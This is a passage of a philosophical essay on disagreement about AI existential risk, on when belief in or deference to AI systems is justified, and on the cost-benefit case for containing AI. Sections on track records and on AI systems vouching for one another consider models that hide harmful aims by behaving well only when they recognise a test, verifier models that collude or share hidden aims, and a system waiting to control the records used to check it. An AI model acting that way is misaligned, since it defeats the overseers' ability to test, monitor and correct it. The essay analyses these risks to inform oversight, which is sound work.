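So the guests talked a lot about present facts but rarely disagreed about them. One pair was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people exaggerate the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both think extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

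Debates about jobs followed a similar pattern, and nearly half of the root disagreements in them were about forecasts. The dispute over AI companions was more about values and definitions, such as what counts as a real relationship, though the sample was too small to be sure.

The results fit the idea that people disagree about AI risk because of what they assume about the future. But the classification doesn't distinguish causal premises that are well-supported conclusions from those the speaker takes for granted. Speakers left about a third of the causal premises unstated, and the models had to supply them. Some of these are probably starting assumptions, and others may be claims the speaker could have defended if Fridman had asked.

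The interviews run from April 2018 to March 2026, so a pair may include someone who spoke before ChatGPT existed and someone who spoke years after, and some of their disagreement could come from having different evidence. The sample also contains only people one host invited. Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support for their finding that values matter little to the dispute over existential risk. It gives less support than they suggest, because its main question was about the probability of an event, which doesn't directly depend on anyone's values.

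Pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises, and optimistic ones had 5.47. We would expect a difference in this direction if people who predict a break with the past have more to explain. But the difference is less than half a premise, so the podcast gives little evidence that the two sides differ greatly in their preference for long arguments.

### Whether sceptics have heard the arguments

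Unfamiliarity with the case for concern could explain scepticism about AI risk without any appeal to starting assumptions. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he emailed. Their answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that we can control and switch off, and others saw it as a potential agent that might resist. The first group tended to know less about AI safety research. For example, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than ourselves) agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew it fairly well.

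Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain more of the scepticism than disagreement does, but his evidence is weak. He measured how well people knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry may also lead people to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

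The survey's abstract is also misleading when it says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, because 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the rest knew a little about it.

The two clusters overlap more than their names suggest. Of the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Field also randomly assigned people one of four short readings, including an ordinary news story about AI as a comparison. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but he couldn't show that the readings had made a difference. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, so he could easily have missed a modest effect.

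The adversarial collaboration is a better test of Field's suggestion. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026. Soares presented the argument of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and Kestin, a physicist, then raised objections for about 35 minutes. Eighty-nine people answered the same questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. This exaggerates the change, because 61% of the audience stayed in the same band and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

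People who had known least about the subject moved most:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this pattern if arguments work mainly the first time someone hears them. The expert row depends on two people who changed their answers, so it shows very little. There was no comparison group or later survey, and some people may have given the answer that seemed expected. The audience had chosen to come and were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so it is not surprising that their estimates were far above the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

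Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave about the same estimates as people who didn't. This is evidence against the idea that familiarity alone makes people worry, at least among those who choose to attend such an event.

Measured in odds, the Harvard audience moved only slightly more in an hour than the sceptics did in eight weeks, though its shift in percentage points was much larger. The odds implied by the audience's average answer rose by a factor of about 1.3, and the median sceptic's odds rose by a factor of 1.2. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, but the same evidence can move someone near 50% by several percentage points and barely change the answer of someone near zero. So the number of percentage points people move is a poor guide to how open-minded they are.

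### How the forecasts have done

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers, on subjects including bioweapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall.

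If one group had been much more accurate, we would have had some reason to trust its long-term forecasts more, but the groups tied. The check was also unlikely to show which group was better at forecasting AI, because they had often agreed about its near future and disagreed only about where it would lead. And the results come from all the experts in the tournament, many of whom don't study AI.

The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The experts' error was half the size of the superforecasters', but choosing one question after seeing the answer is a bad way to compare forecasters.

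This result should weaken a sceptic's assumption that things change slowly, at least about what AI can do. It has less bearing on whether society changes slowly, or whether capable AI would have dangerous aims. Both groups already thought very capable AI would probably arrive by 2100, and they disagreed mainly about what would happen then.

### Whether either side is unjustified

Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to make lasting disagreement a sign of irrationality. If two ideally rational people start with the same prior, and their rationality and current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be the same. Common knowledge means that each person knows these things, knows that the other knows them, and so on. They don't need to exchange evidence, because each can treat the other's opinion as a sign of what the other knows.

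*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. If the participants in the collaboration were otherwise ideal reasoners, their disagreement would show that their priors differed, not that anyone had reasoned badly. But they weren't ideal reasoners, and they may have doubted one another's judgement. So we can't use the theorem to infer from their disagreement that either group was unjustified, and the theorem doesn't justify either group's prior.

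Each participant did learn that thoughtful people disagreed with her, which may be a defeater for her own estimate. Feldman would probably advise her to suspend judgement, but it is unclear what that means for a probability, since she still has to decide how seriously to take the risk. She might split the difference with the other side. Averaging 0.12% and 20% gives about 10%, but taking the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.7%. Someone who wants to be fair to both groups has to choose between these methods, even though one gives an estimate about six times as high as the other.

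Even the lower figure would have worried most of the sceptics, one of whom wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The two groups accepted the same facts, agreed on most near-term forecasts, and could name test results that would change both groups' views, so on the whole this is not a deep disagreement in Fogelin's sense. Starting assumptions probably explain much of their disagreement about the rest of this century, but evidence can gradually weaken those assumptions, even if no single result before 2030 is likely to weaken them much.

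Their disagreement about long theoretical arguments comes closest to being deep, because it concerns what counts as evidence. If a sceptic gives such arguments almost no weight, another long argument won't persuade her to give them more. The Forecasting Research Institute has proposed checking whether people who trust these arguments forecast better or worse than people who don't. Both groups care about forecasting records, so neither could dismiss this test of their starting assumptions as begging the question.

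## What could justify trusting an AI system

People who disagree about the long-term risks of AI still have to decide how far to trust the systems they use now. Suppose Anna asks a chatbot whether her new sleeping pills can cause false memories, and it answers that they can. She may believe the answer. She may also let an AI agent order her repeat prescriptions, while keeping a spare box of pills in case it fails. If she gives the agent access to her email and bank account, she is counting on it to behave well in situations she will never check.

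*Relying* on a system means acting as if it will do its job. Anna can reasonably rely on the agent to order her pills if the convenience outweighs the harm a failure would do, and the spare box makes that harm small. She doesn't have to believe that the agent is any good. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that many programmers distrust the accuracy of AI coding assistants and use them anyway. The paper criticises researchers who measure trust by how often programmers accept a system's suggestions.

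*Believing* an answer requires more than finding it convenient, because convenience isn't evidence that it's true. *Trusting a system's aims* means expecting it to act acceptably even where nobody can check or correct it. A record of accurate answers doesn't justify that expectation by itself. A system might know a lot about medicine and still order whichever brand of pill pays its developer the most.

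Baltes and colleagues report that most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus some extra factor. On Carolyn McLeod's analysis, someone who trusts a person relies on that person's competence and willingness, and is open to betrayal. Some writers conclude that nobody can trust an AI system, because something without consciousness can't betray anyone. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on trustworthy AI, called the term "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense. He may be right about the term, but the agent could empty Anna's bank account whether or not that would count as betrayal, so she still has to decide whether to rely on it.

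### Whether we may believe what we are told

Philosophers call learning from what others tell us *testimony*. David Hume wrote that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). He thought we believe witnesses because experience has shown us that people usually tell the truth. *Reductionists*, who follow Hume, hold that a hearer is justified only if she has reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately come from testimony, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. Thomas Reid, by contrast, thought that nature, or God, has disposed people to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker is not to be trusted. On his view, we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason to doubt it.

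Reductionists have trouble with ordinary cases. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows almost nothing about him. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without checking their parents' record. Trying to establish that people are generally truthful may also lead to circular reasoning, if we check Alice's word by asking Bill, Bill's by asking Carly, and Carly's by asking Alice. Some reductionists therefore ask only for evidence about the particular speaker on the particular subject. For example, if a friend often says he has a new pet, we can go to his house and look.

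Reid's followers have to explain why they are not gullible. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook. It appears to be in English, and in it the aliens report that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it would be foolish.

Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that a person may accept what a source presents as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason not to. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) identifies two default entitlements behind this view, one to rely on our own understanding of the message and one to rely on the rationality of its source. Roughly, Burge thinks that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational being and that reason is a guide to truth. As with Wright's entitlements, a hearer doesn't have to know any of this.

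### Whether the default covers a chatbot

Reid's reasons don't apply well to AI. A chatbot has no natural disposition to tell the truth, and people learned to sense when a speaker is lying or guessing by dealing with other people. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a mock trial in which jurors found the more confident witnesses more credible. A chatbot can be just as fluent when it is wrong, so how confident it sounds is a poor guide to whether it is right. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies we use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new kind of challenge.

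Burge's argument works only if intelligible text is a sign of a rational source. Until recently it nearly always was. But language models learn to produce intelligible text from text people have written, and they can do so whether or not anything rational has assessed the claims in it. In this respect, their output is like the aliens' notebook, although we know much more about how their output is produced.

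AI output may also lack sincerity, accountability and belief. We can learn from something that lacks sincerity, such as a thermometer, but we lose one of the usual reasons for believing a speaker, which is that an honest person wouldn't say something unless she thought it was true. Accountability gives speakers a reason to be careful. A pharmacist who gives dangerous advice may lose her licence, while a chatbot has nothing to lose. Its developer may lose customers or a lawsuit, but that risk has little effect on any single answer.

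Whether a speaker believes a statement seems to matter less than one might expect in deciding whether to trust it. A newsreader who isn't listening to her own words can still inform her viewers that a bridge has closed. But she is passing on what a reporter found out, whereas a language model can combine pieces of many texts into a claim that nobody has checked.

So the default right probably doesn't cover a chatbot about which we have no evidence. This is less of a problem than it would be for human testimony, because evidence about a chatbot is easier to get. A researcher can ask the same chatbot ten thousand questions with known answers, which nobody could do with every stranger. Anna can also check what the chatbot says against the leaflet that came with her pills. Because she can check, Wright's kind of entitlement wouldn't let her take the chatbot's reliability on trust either.

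Evidence that a model is reliable has to cover the kind of task it is being trusted with. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, note that a model may do impressively on one task and fail unexpectedly on a closely related one. Most users will also learn about the tests from other people, so Anna's belief in what the chatbot told her may depend on her belief in what researchers told her. Reid and Burge's default right does apply to researchers.

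### When to defer

Some AI systems are more accurate than most people at a narrow task, and a person who uses one has to decide what to do with her own opinion. On the view that the philosopher Benjamin Lange calls *AI preemptionism*, she should replace her own reasons with the system's verdict. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects this. A system with an excellent record can still miss something that the user knows, and a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained verdict has little left with which to notice a mistake. He thinks that the verdict should be one weighty reason among others. The user should withhold deference if

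- the question is outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees;
- she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise she should defer. Lange thinks that few current systems meet the standard for deference, though some that read medical images come close.

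The best objection is the preemptionist argument that mixing in a less reliable opinion lowers accuracy. Suppose a system correctly judges whether a scan shows a tumour 95% of the time, a doctor does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 23% of the scans, and the system will be right in 83% of those disagreements. The doctor will be right 95% of the time if she always follows the system, but only about 91% of the time if she overrules it in a quarter of their disagreements and picks them no better than at random.

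Lange's last condition makes this mistake easy. The doctor can't see what information the system used, so she can nearly always think of something it may not have used. Overruling it helps only if she is more likely than the system to be right in that disagreement. For example, she might know that the shadow on the scan is a scar from an old operation, when the system had only the scan. If we tighten the condition to cover only information of this kind, Lange's rule is a good one, but it is closer to preemptionism than he suggests, because in ordinary cases the user defers while watching for a reason not to.

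Lange tells users when to defer to an AI system. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, ask what would make a system deserve that deference. They have three requirements. The system should be *competent*, which includes telling established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and keeping its information up to date. If it learns there is a new pope, for example, it should revise its answers about the Catholic Church's views where they depend on who the pope is. Its claims should be *falsifiable*, so it should give its evidence and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. It should also *behave virtuously*, by being truthful, admitting the limits of what it knows, and revising its claims when the evidence changes. Marchal and colleagues consider reliable behaviour of this sort enough,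 whatever is going on inside the system.

However, a system could appear to meet these requirements without meeting them. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning today's models write out may be a rationalisation of an answer they reached in some other way. This need not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is true, since she can look up the evidence and judge whether it supports the conclusion. But it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know the system's aims, because a system that is always truthful and one that is truthful only when somebody might check will behave the same way under observation.

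Explanations can also make users rely on a system too much, and research cited by Marchal and colleagues found that the mere presence of an explanation was enough to do this. A user may accept a correct answer because she has examined the evidence, or because the screen's layout made the answer look authoritative. Karnatak and colleagues point out that counting how often users accept correct answers can't distinguish these cases. They hold that relying on a particular answer is warranted only if the system signals its limits, lets this user inspect and challenge the answer, and treats her and the people affected as having knowledge that counts.

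These conditions seem too strong for justified belief. A nurse is justified in believing a well-tested thermometer, which meets none of them. Karnatak and colleagues limit their claim to high-stakes uses of generative AI, where it is more plausible because errors are so uneven that a system's average accuracy is weaker evidence about any one answer. But even in a hospital, a user with good evidence that a system is accurate on exactly her kind of question seems to have good reason to believe it.

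Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a more basic worry, that a language model only continues text in likely ways and cannot form, hold or revise beliefs. They list seven differences between its output and human judgement, including that it doesn't perceive the world, reason from causes, or monitor its own uncertainty and hold back when that uncertainty is high. They think the problem remains even when the answers are accurate, because users feel they know something without having evaluated anything.

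A strong reliabilist reply is that thermometers don't form beliefs either, yet we are justified in believing what they show. Marchal and colleagues likewise say that a system doesn't need to understand truth as long as it reliably tracks it. A model that chooses likely words can still track the truth if training makes true continuations the likely ones. Marchal and colleagues also report early signs that leading models can monitor their uncertainty, though these models are often overconfident, so it is too strong to say that models can't do this at all. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right to worry about users. Someone who accepts an answer only because it reads well has a poor reason for believing it, even if it is correct.

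### What a good record shows

Suppose a chatbot answers 300 test questions without a mistake. A chatbot that got 1% of such questions wrong would have only about a 5% chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). The test is therefore good evidence that the chatbot's error rate is below 1% on questions like those in the test. To conclude anything about other questions, we have to assume that they are similar in the relevant ways, and justifying that assumption is a small version of Hume's problem of induction.

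This assumption can fail without any deception. The sepsis tool that Narayanan and Kapoor describe did far worse in hospitals than in its developer's tests. A hospital that bought the tool after reading the test results might have been justified in trusting it, but the trust was misplaced. Baltes and colleagues describe a similar philosophical distinction between *justified* trust, which rests on good evidence, and *well-grounded* trust, which matches how trustworthy something is. Someone who reads forged performance reports may be justified in trusting an unreliable system, and someone who guesses luckily may trust a reliable one without good evidence.

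Records are harder to interpret when the question is about a system's aims, because a system that can tell tests from real use could behave well only in tests. Suppose a developer assigns a prior of 1% to its new model having harmful aims and hiding them whenever it recognises a test. The model then passes fifty tests in which it could have misbehaved. Assume that a model with harmful aims would misbehave in any test it failed to recognise, and that a model with good aims would always pass.

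| Share of tests that a harmful model would recognise | Chance that it would pass all fifty | Developer's probability of harmful aims afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 61% | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.95% |

The fifty passes are strong evidence in the second row and almost worthless in the last. To know which row applies, the developer needs separate evidence about how well the model recognises tests. Someone with the default mistrust that Carlsmith calls deep atheism might start with a prior much higher than 1%, but the tests should multiply her odds by the same factor.

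One way to gather evidence about whether an AI system can be trusted is to check a random sample of its real work after it has finished. The system can't tell which tasks will be checked, so it can't behave well only on those. If the sample contains no bad behaviour, the rest of the work probably doesn't either. But this is evidence only about ordinary work. A system with harmful aims might wait for an opportunity that its ordinary work has never offered, such as control over the records that people use to check it.

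For opportunities like that, developers would need evidence about what produces the system's behaviour. Marchal and colleagues hope that research into models' internal workings will one day let auditors verify how a model weighs evidence, but warn that these methods may not work on the largest models.

### AI systems that vouch for one another

People can't read everything that AI systems produce, so developers use some systems to check others. Marchal and colleagues describe models that grade other models' output during training, and suggest that when two trustworthy agents give conflicting information, a third "verifier" agent could examine their records and decide between them. If we then ask a fourth system whether the verifier is reliable, we start to form a circle like that of Alice, Bill and Carly. Having a system grade its own answers is no better a test than Roxanne's checking her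 fuel gauge by reading it again.

Approval from a second AI system does little to justify trusting the first unless the two make different mistakes. Suppose the first system's answers are right 90% of the time, and the second approves 95% of the right ones. If it approves only 10% of the wrong ones, an approved answer is about 99% likely to be right. But if the two systems learned from much the same data and share most of their mistakes, the second might approve 80% of the wrong answers, and an approved answer would be only about 91% likely to be right. If the second system approves wrong answers as often as right ones, its approval adds no evidence, and running a hundred copies of it doesn't change that.

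Marchal and colleagues give reasons to expect AI agents to share mistakes. Many agents learn from overlapping data and have similar objectives, and they could even collude by producing material that seems to come from several independent sources.

An independent check must be likely to disagree with the system when the system is wrong. This requires that the check's errors have different causes from the system's, and that the system be unable to influence the check's verdict. Someone must also have measured how often the check misses mistakes, using questions whose answers people know by other means. A model from another company doesn't automatically qualify, since it may have learned from the same web pages.

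Mathematics has the clearest example of checking an AI system's work instead of trusting the system. An AI system may find a proof that is too long for anyone to follow, but a simple proof-checking program can verify every step. Mathematicians then only have to trust the checker, whose code people can inspect, and their own judgement that the formal statement means what they intended. Similarly, someone whose AI agent makes purchases can check what it bought by reading their bank statement.

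A check only has to be independent of the source Anna is doubting. It can't be independent of everything, since she has to use her eyes to read the statement. This is why AI systems are least useful for confirming that one another's aims are good. If a training method tends to produce some hidden aim, a second model trained the same way may have it too, so its approval of the first model would be little evidence.

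### A theorem about accuracy and trust

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, as they define those terms. This seems to show that trust in a very capable AI system is always misplaced.

- An *AI system* takes an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains, for example by answering "don't know".
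- It is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. On every instance, it either answers correctly or abstains.
- It is *trusted* by a group of people if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- It is a *human-level reasoning* system if, for every instance to which a human has a provably correct solution, it can also find a solution with a probability above zero.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that if a system is accurate and some group trusts it, then it is not a human-level reasoning system. They prove this for several tasks, including judging whether a computer program will always finish running.

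Their proof adapts the methods of Gödel and Alan Turing. In the simplest case, the system always gives a definite response, and the same one each time. We write a program, *G*, that queries the system about whether *G* itself will finish. If the system outputs that it will, *G* runs forever. If the system outputs anything else, *G* stops at once.

1. Suppose the system answers that *G* will finish. Then *G* runs forever, so the answer is false. An accurate system therefore never gives it.
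2. So the system gives some other response, and *G* stops at once.
3. Anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can follow steps 1 and 2, and so can prove that *G* finishes.
4. The system can't give that answer, so there is a problem that these people can solve and it can't.

The system can't answer that *G* will run forever either, since that would be false, so it has to abstain. Training a new version to handle *G* doesn't solve the problem, because we can write another program that queries the new version about the program's own behavior.

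The theorem doesn't show that anyone is wrong to trust the system. Its proof works only if the people who trust the system are right about it. If the system made mistakes, it might answer that *G* will finish. *G* would then run forever, and their "proof" would have led them to a false conclusion. The theorem limits what an accurate and trusted system can do, but leaves open whether people have good grounds for thinking that a system is accurate.

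Abstaining on *G* is also a very small failing, yet it would keep a system that solved every other problem better than any human from counting as a human-level reasoning system. People have blind spots of the same kind. Suppose we ask Anna, "Will you fail to answer 'yes' to this question?" If she says yes, she is wrong. If she says nothing, the correct answer is yes, and everyone but Anna could have given it. We wouldn't conclude from this that Anna reasons less well than everyone else.

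The definitions also have the odd consequence that a machine can stop being a human-level reasoning system when somebody starts to trust it, even though its abilities haven't changed. If nobody assumes that the system is accurate, and nobody can prove that it is, then nobody can use this argument to prove that *G* finishes, so the system's failure to solve *G* doesn't count against it.

Trust in real systems is also much weaker than the assumption in the theorem. Anna doesn't believe that her chatbot never makes a false claim, and she doesn't believe that of her memory either. Löb's theorem was no threat to her trust in her memory for a similar reason. Panigrahy and Sharan weaken the accuracy requirement in a second theorem, where any probability the system gives only has to be within 0.25 of the true one. They show that such a system must still abstain on some program that provably finishes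 at least 99% of the time. But the system has to meet even this looser standard on every program. A real system could be right about nearly all the programs that people write, and its users could have good evidence of that from an independent check.

The result matters for anyone who hopes to build a perfect checker. Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to other questions about what programs do, including whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. An accurate and trusted checker for harmful states would have to abstain on some programs that people could prove harmless. A company could still use the checker and refuse to run any program on which it abstained. The company would lose a few harmless programs, but every approved program would be safe by the company's definition.

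## Whether containing an AI requires a justified belief that it is dangerous

In 1877 the English mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send an old ship to sea with emigrants aboard. He suspects that it needs expensive repairs, but he reminds himself that it has come home safely from many voyages, that Providence will protect the passengers, and that he should not distrust its builders. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes that it is sound. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, killing everyone aboard, and he collects the insurance.

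Clifford blamed the shipowner for the deaths because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". He thought the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2022) quotes his general principle that nobody may ever believe anything "upon insufficient evidence". By "evidence" he seems to have meant experience and reasoning that bear on whether a belief is true, so the money the owner saved doesn't count.

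William James replied to W. K. Clifford in 1896 that some choices can't wait for evidence. He called a choice *forced* if refusing to choose has the same result as choosing one of the options. *The Ethics of Belief* (2012), which compares the two men, gives moral decisions and religious beliefs as cases where James defended a right to believe on inadequate evidence. James limited this right to important questions that evidence can't settle, so it wouldn't have excused Clifford's shipowner, who could have had the hull inspected.

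AI developers also face a forced choice, because while they wait to find out whether a new system is dangerous, they either limit it or they don't. But James's point about forced choices shows only that they have to act before they have the evidence, not that they have to believe anything yet about what the system would do.

### Acting without believing

Clifford expected the objection that a belief can be judged separately from the action. His shipowner might say that he is certain the ship is sound but still feels it his duty to have her examined. Clifford agreed that this duty remains however certain the shipowner is, but he thought the belief was still at fault, because nobody who already holds a strong belief can investigate the question fairly. That is a good reason not to believe too soon. But if even a man who is certain his ship is sound should have her examined, a precaution doesn't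 require a belief that there is danger.

*Containment* means limiting what an AI system can reach or do, whatever its aims turn out to be. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance helps to describe the attitude behind it. For Cohen, to *believe* a claim is to be disposed to feel that it is true, which a person can't just decide to do. To *accept* a claim is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to do or think, whether or not it feels true. A lawyer preparing a defence can accept that her client is innocent while believing that he is guilty. Engineers can likewise plan on the premise that a new system has harmful aims, even if they believe that its aims are probably good.

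People who adopt the premise that an AI has harmful aims, without believing it, still need a reason for choosing that premise. Otherwise, they could just as easily adopt the same premise about an office printer. The danger must be likely and serious enough to justify the precautions. To judge that, they need a reasonable estimate of its probability, but they don't need to believe that the AI is dangerous. Similarly, a family can reasonably buy a smoke alarm without believing, or adopting as a premise, that the house will burn down this year.

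### When containment is worth the cost

The simplest rule is to contain a system when

probability of disaster × loss averted > cost of containment.

If we assume for now that containment always works, the rule is to contain a system when the probability of disaster without containment is greater than the loss from containment divided by the loss from disaster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* similarly recommends halting any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits.

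By the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the median sceptic put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. If they used these figures in the rule, they would decide as follows.

| Cost of containment as a share of the loss | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Contain | Contain |
| 1% | Don't contain | Contain |
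| 10% | Don't contain | Contain |
| 30% | Don't contain | Don't contain |

Suppose the disaster would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. The sceptic should be willing to pay up to $120 billion to prevent it, and the concerned participant up to $20 trillion. They can therefore agree on any measure that would prevent it for less than $120 billion, even though their estimates of its probability differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Neither believes that the disaster will happen, since even the concerned participant gives it only a 20% chance.

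The forecasts aren't quite the figures the rule requires, because they cover all AI systems until 2100 and take into account the precautions the forecaster expects people to take. A sceptic might put the risk at 0.12% because she expects developers to contain dangerous systems, but at 5% if nobody contained anything. She couldn't then use the lower figure to argue that containment isn't worthwhile.

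It also matters who bears the loss. Clifford's shipowner would have paid for the repairs himself, but other people drowned and his insurers paid for the ship. An AI company is in a similar position if it would have to pay for containment but could not pay for the disaster. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so at a probability of 0.12% it has a financial reason to spend only $1.2 billion on containment, a hundredth of what the sceptic thinks worthwhile for everyone. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for safety documentation and accountability that draw on liability in nuclear energy, aviation software and health care. Liability can give a company a financial reason to prevent losses to others, but only up to what the company is worth.

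### Containment that fails or does harm

Containment may prevent only some disasters, and it may cause others. Let *p* be the probability of disaster without it, *e* the share of those disasters that it prevents, and *r* the probability that it causes an equally bad disaster. The rule becomes

(*e* × *p* − *r*) × loss > cost.

If containment works half the time and has no risks of its own, the most that each person should pay falls by half, to 0.06% of the loss for the sceptic and 10% for the concerned participant. If *r*, the risk from containment itself, is 0.1%, the concerned participant should still pay up to 9.9% of the loss. But the sceptic should refuse containment even if it is free, because she thinks it would cause more disasters than it prevented. The two could agree about how well containment works and what its side effects are, and still disagree about whether it makes people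 safer.

Containment could cause a disaster by slowing down careful developers until a careless one overtakes them. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. If every developer had to take the same precautions, this risk would be smaller, and no company would fall behind by being careful.

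The rule is hardest to accept when the probability is tiny and the loss is vast. Suppose a disaster would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives. A one-in-a-trillion chance of it is then an expected loss of 10,000 lives, so by the rule we should sacrifice thousands of living people to remove that chance. In a 2009 dialogue by Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can promise enough to make the exchange look worthwhile.

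Such small probabilities are also impossible to check, as Narayanan and Kapoor's calculations about forecasting records show. Nobody can tell whether a risk is one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion. Containment could have a similarly tiny chance of causing the same loss, in which case the decision would depend on the difference between two probabilities that nobody can estimate.

The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. But if a hundred companies each take a separate 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, each can ignore its own risk under Buffon's rule, although the total is about 1 in 1,000. Such a limit therefore has to apply to everyone's combined risk. The median sceptic's estimate of 0.12%, or about 1 in 830, is well above Buffon's limit, but the lowest sceptical estimate in the project, one in a million, is below it.

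### Ignorance and chance

The rule requires a single probability, and some analysts doubt that anyone should offer one for AI catastrophe. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) distinguishes randomness from ignorance. With a die, randomness is not knowing which side will come up, and ignorance is not knowing what is marked on the sides. Lohn thinks that probability works well for randomness, but that our uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance.

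In his example, we have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. He gives three answers to the question of how strongly to expect a star:

- *Belief*, the strength of the evidence in favour, is 1/6, because we know of one star.
- *Plausibility*, which is what remains after we subtract the evidence against, is 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank.
- Probability is 1/3, if the hidden sides are like the ones we have seen.

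The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is due to the three hidden sides, and it would disappear if we saw them all. The probability of 1/3 depends on an assumption about those sides. Someone who gave each hidden side an even chance of having a star would get 5/12 instead.

Lohn argues that people who give the same probability of catastrophe can hold very different opinions. A person who says 25% may have a Belief of 25% and a Plausibility of 25%, meaning she claims to know everything relevant except how chance will turn out. Or she may have a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, because she has almost no evidence either way. Someone who says 0.1% and someone who says 25% can even have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, but disagree about the case against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as asking for a probability.

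A range of probabilities doesn't always lead to a decision. Suppose Anna will lose $600 if the die shows a star, and she can pay to cancel the roll. She puts the probability of a star between 1/6 and 2/3, so her expected loss is between $100 and $400. She should pay if cancelling costs less than $100, and refuse if it costs more than $400. At a price in between, her range doesn't settle the choice, because its lower probabilities favour refusing, as the sceptic would, and its higher ones favour paying, as the concerned participant would.

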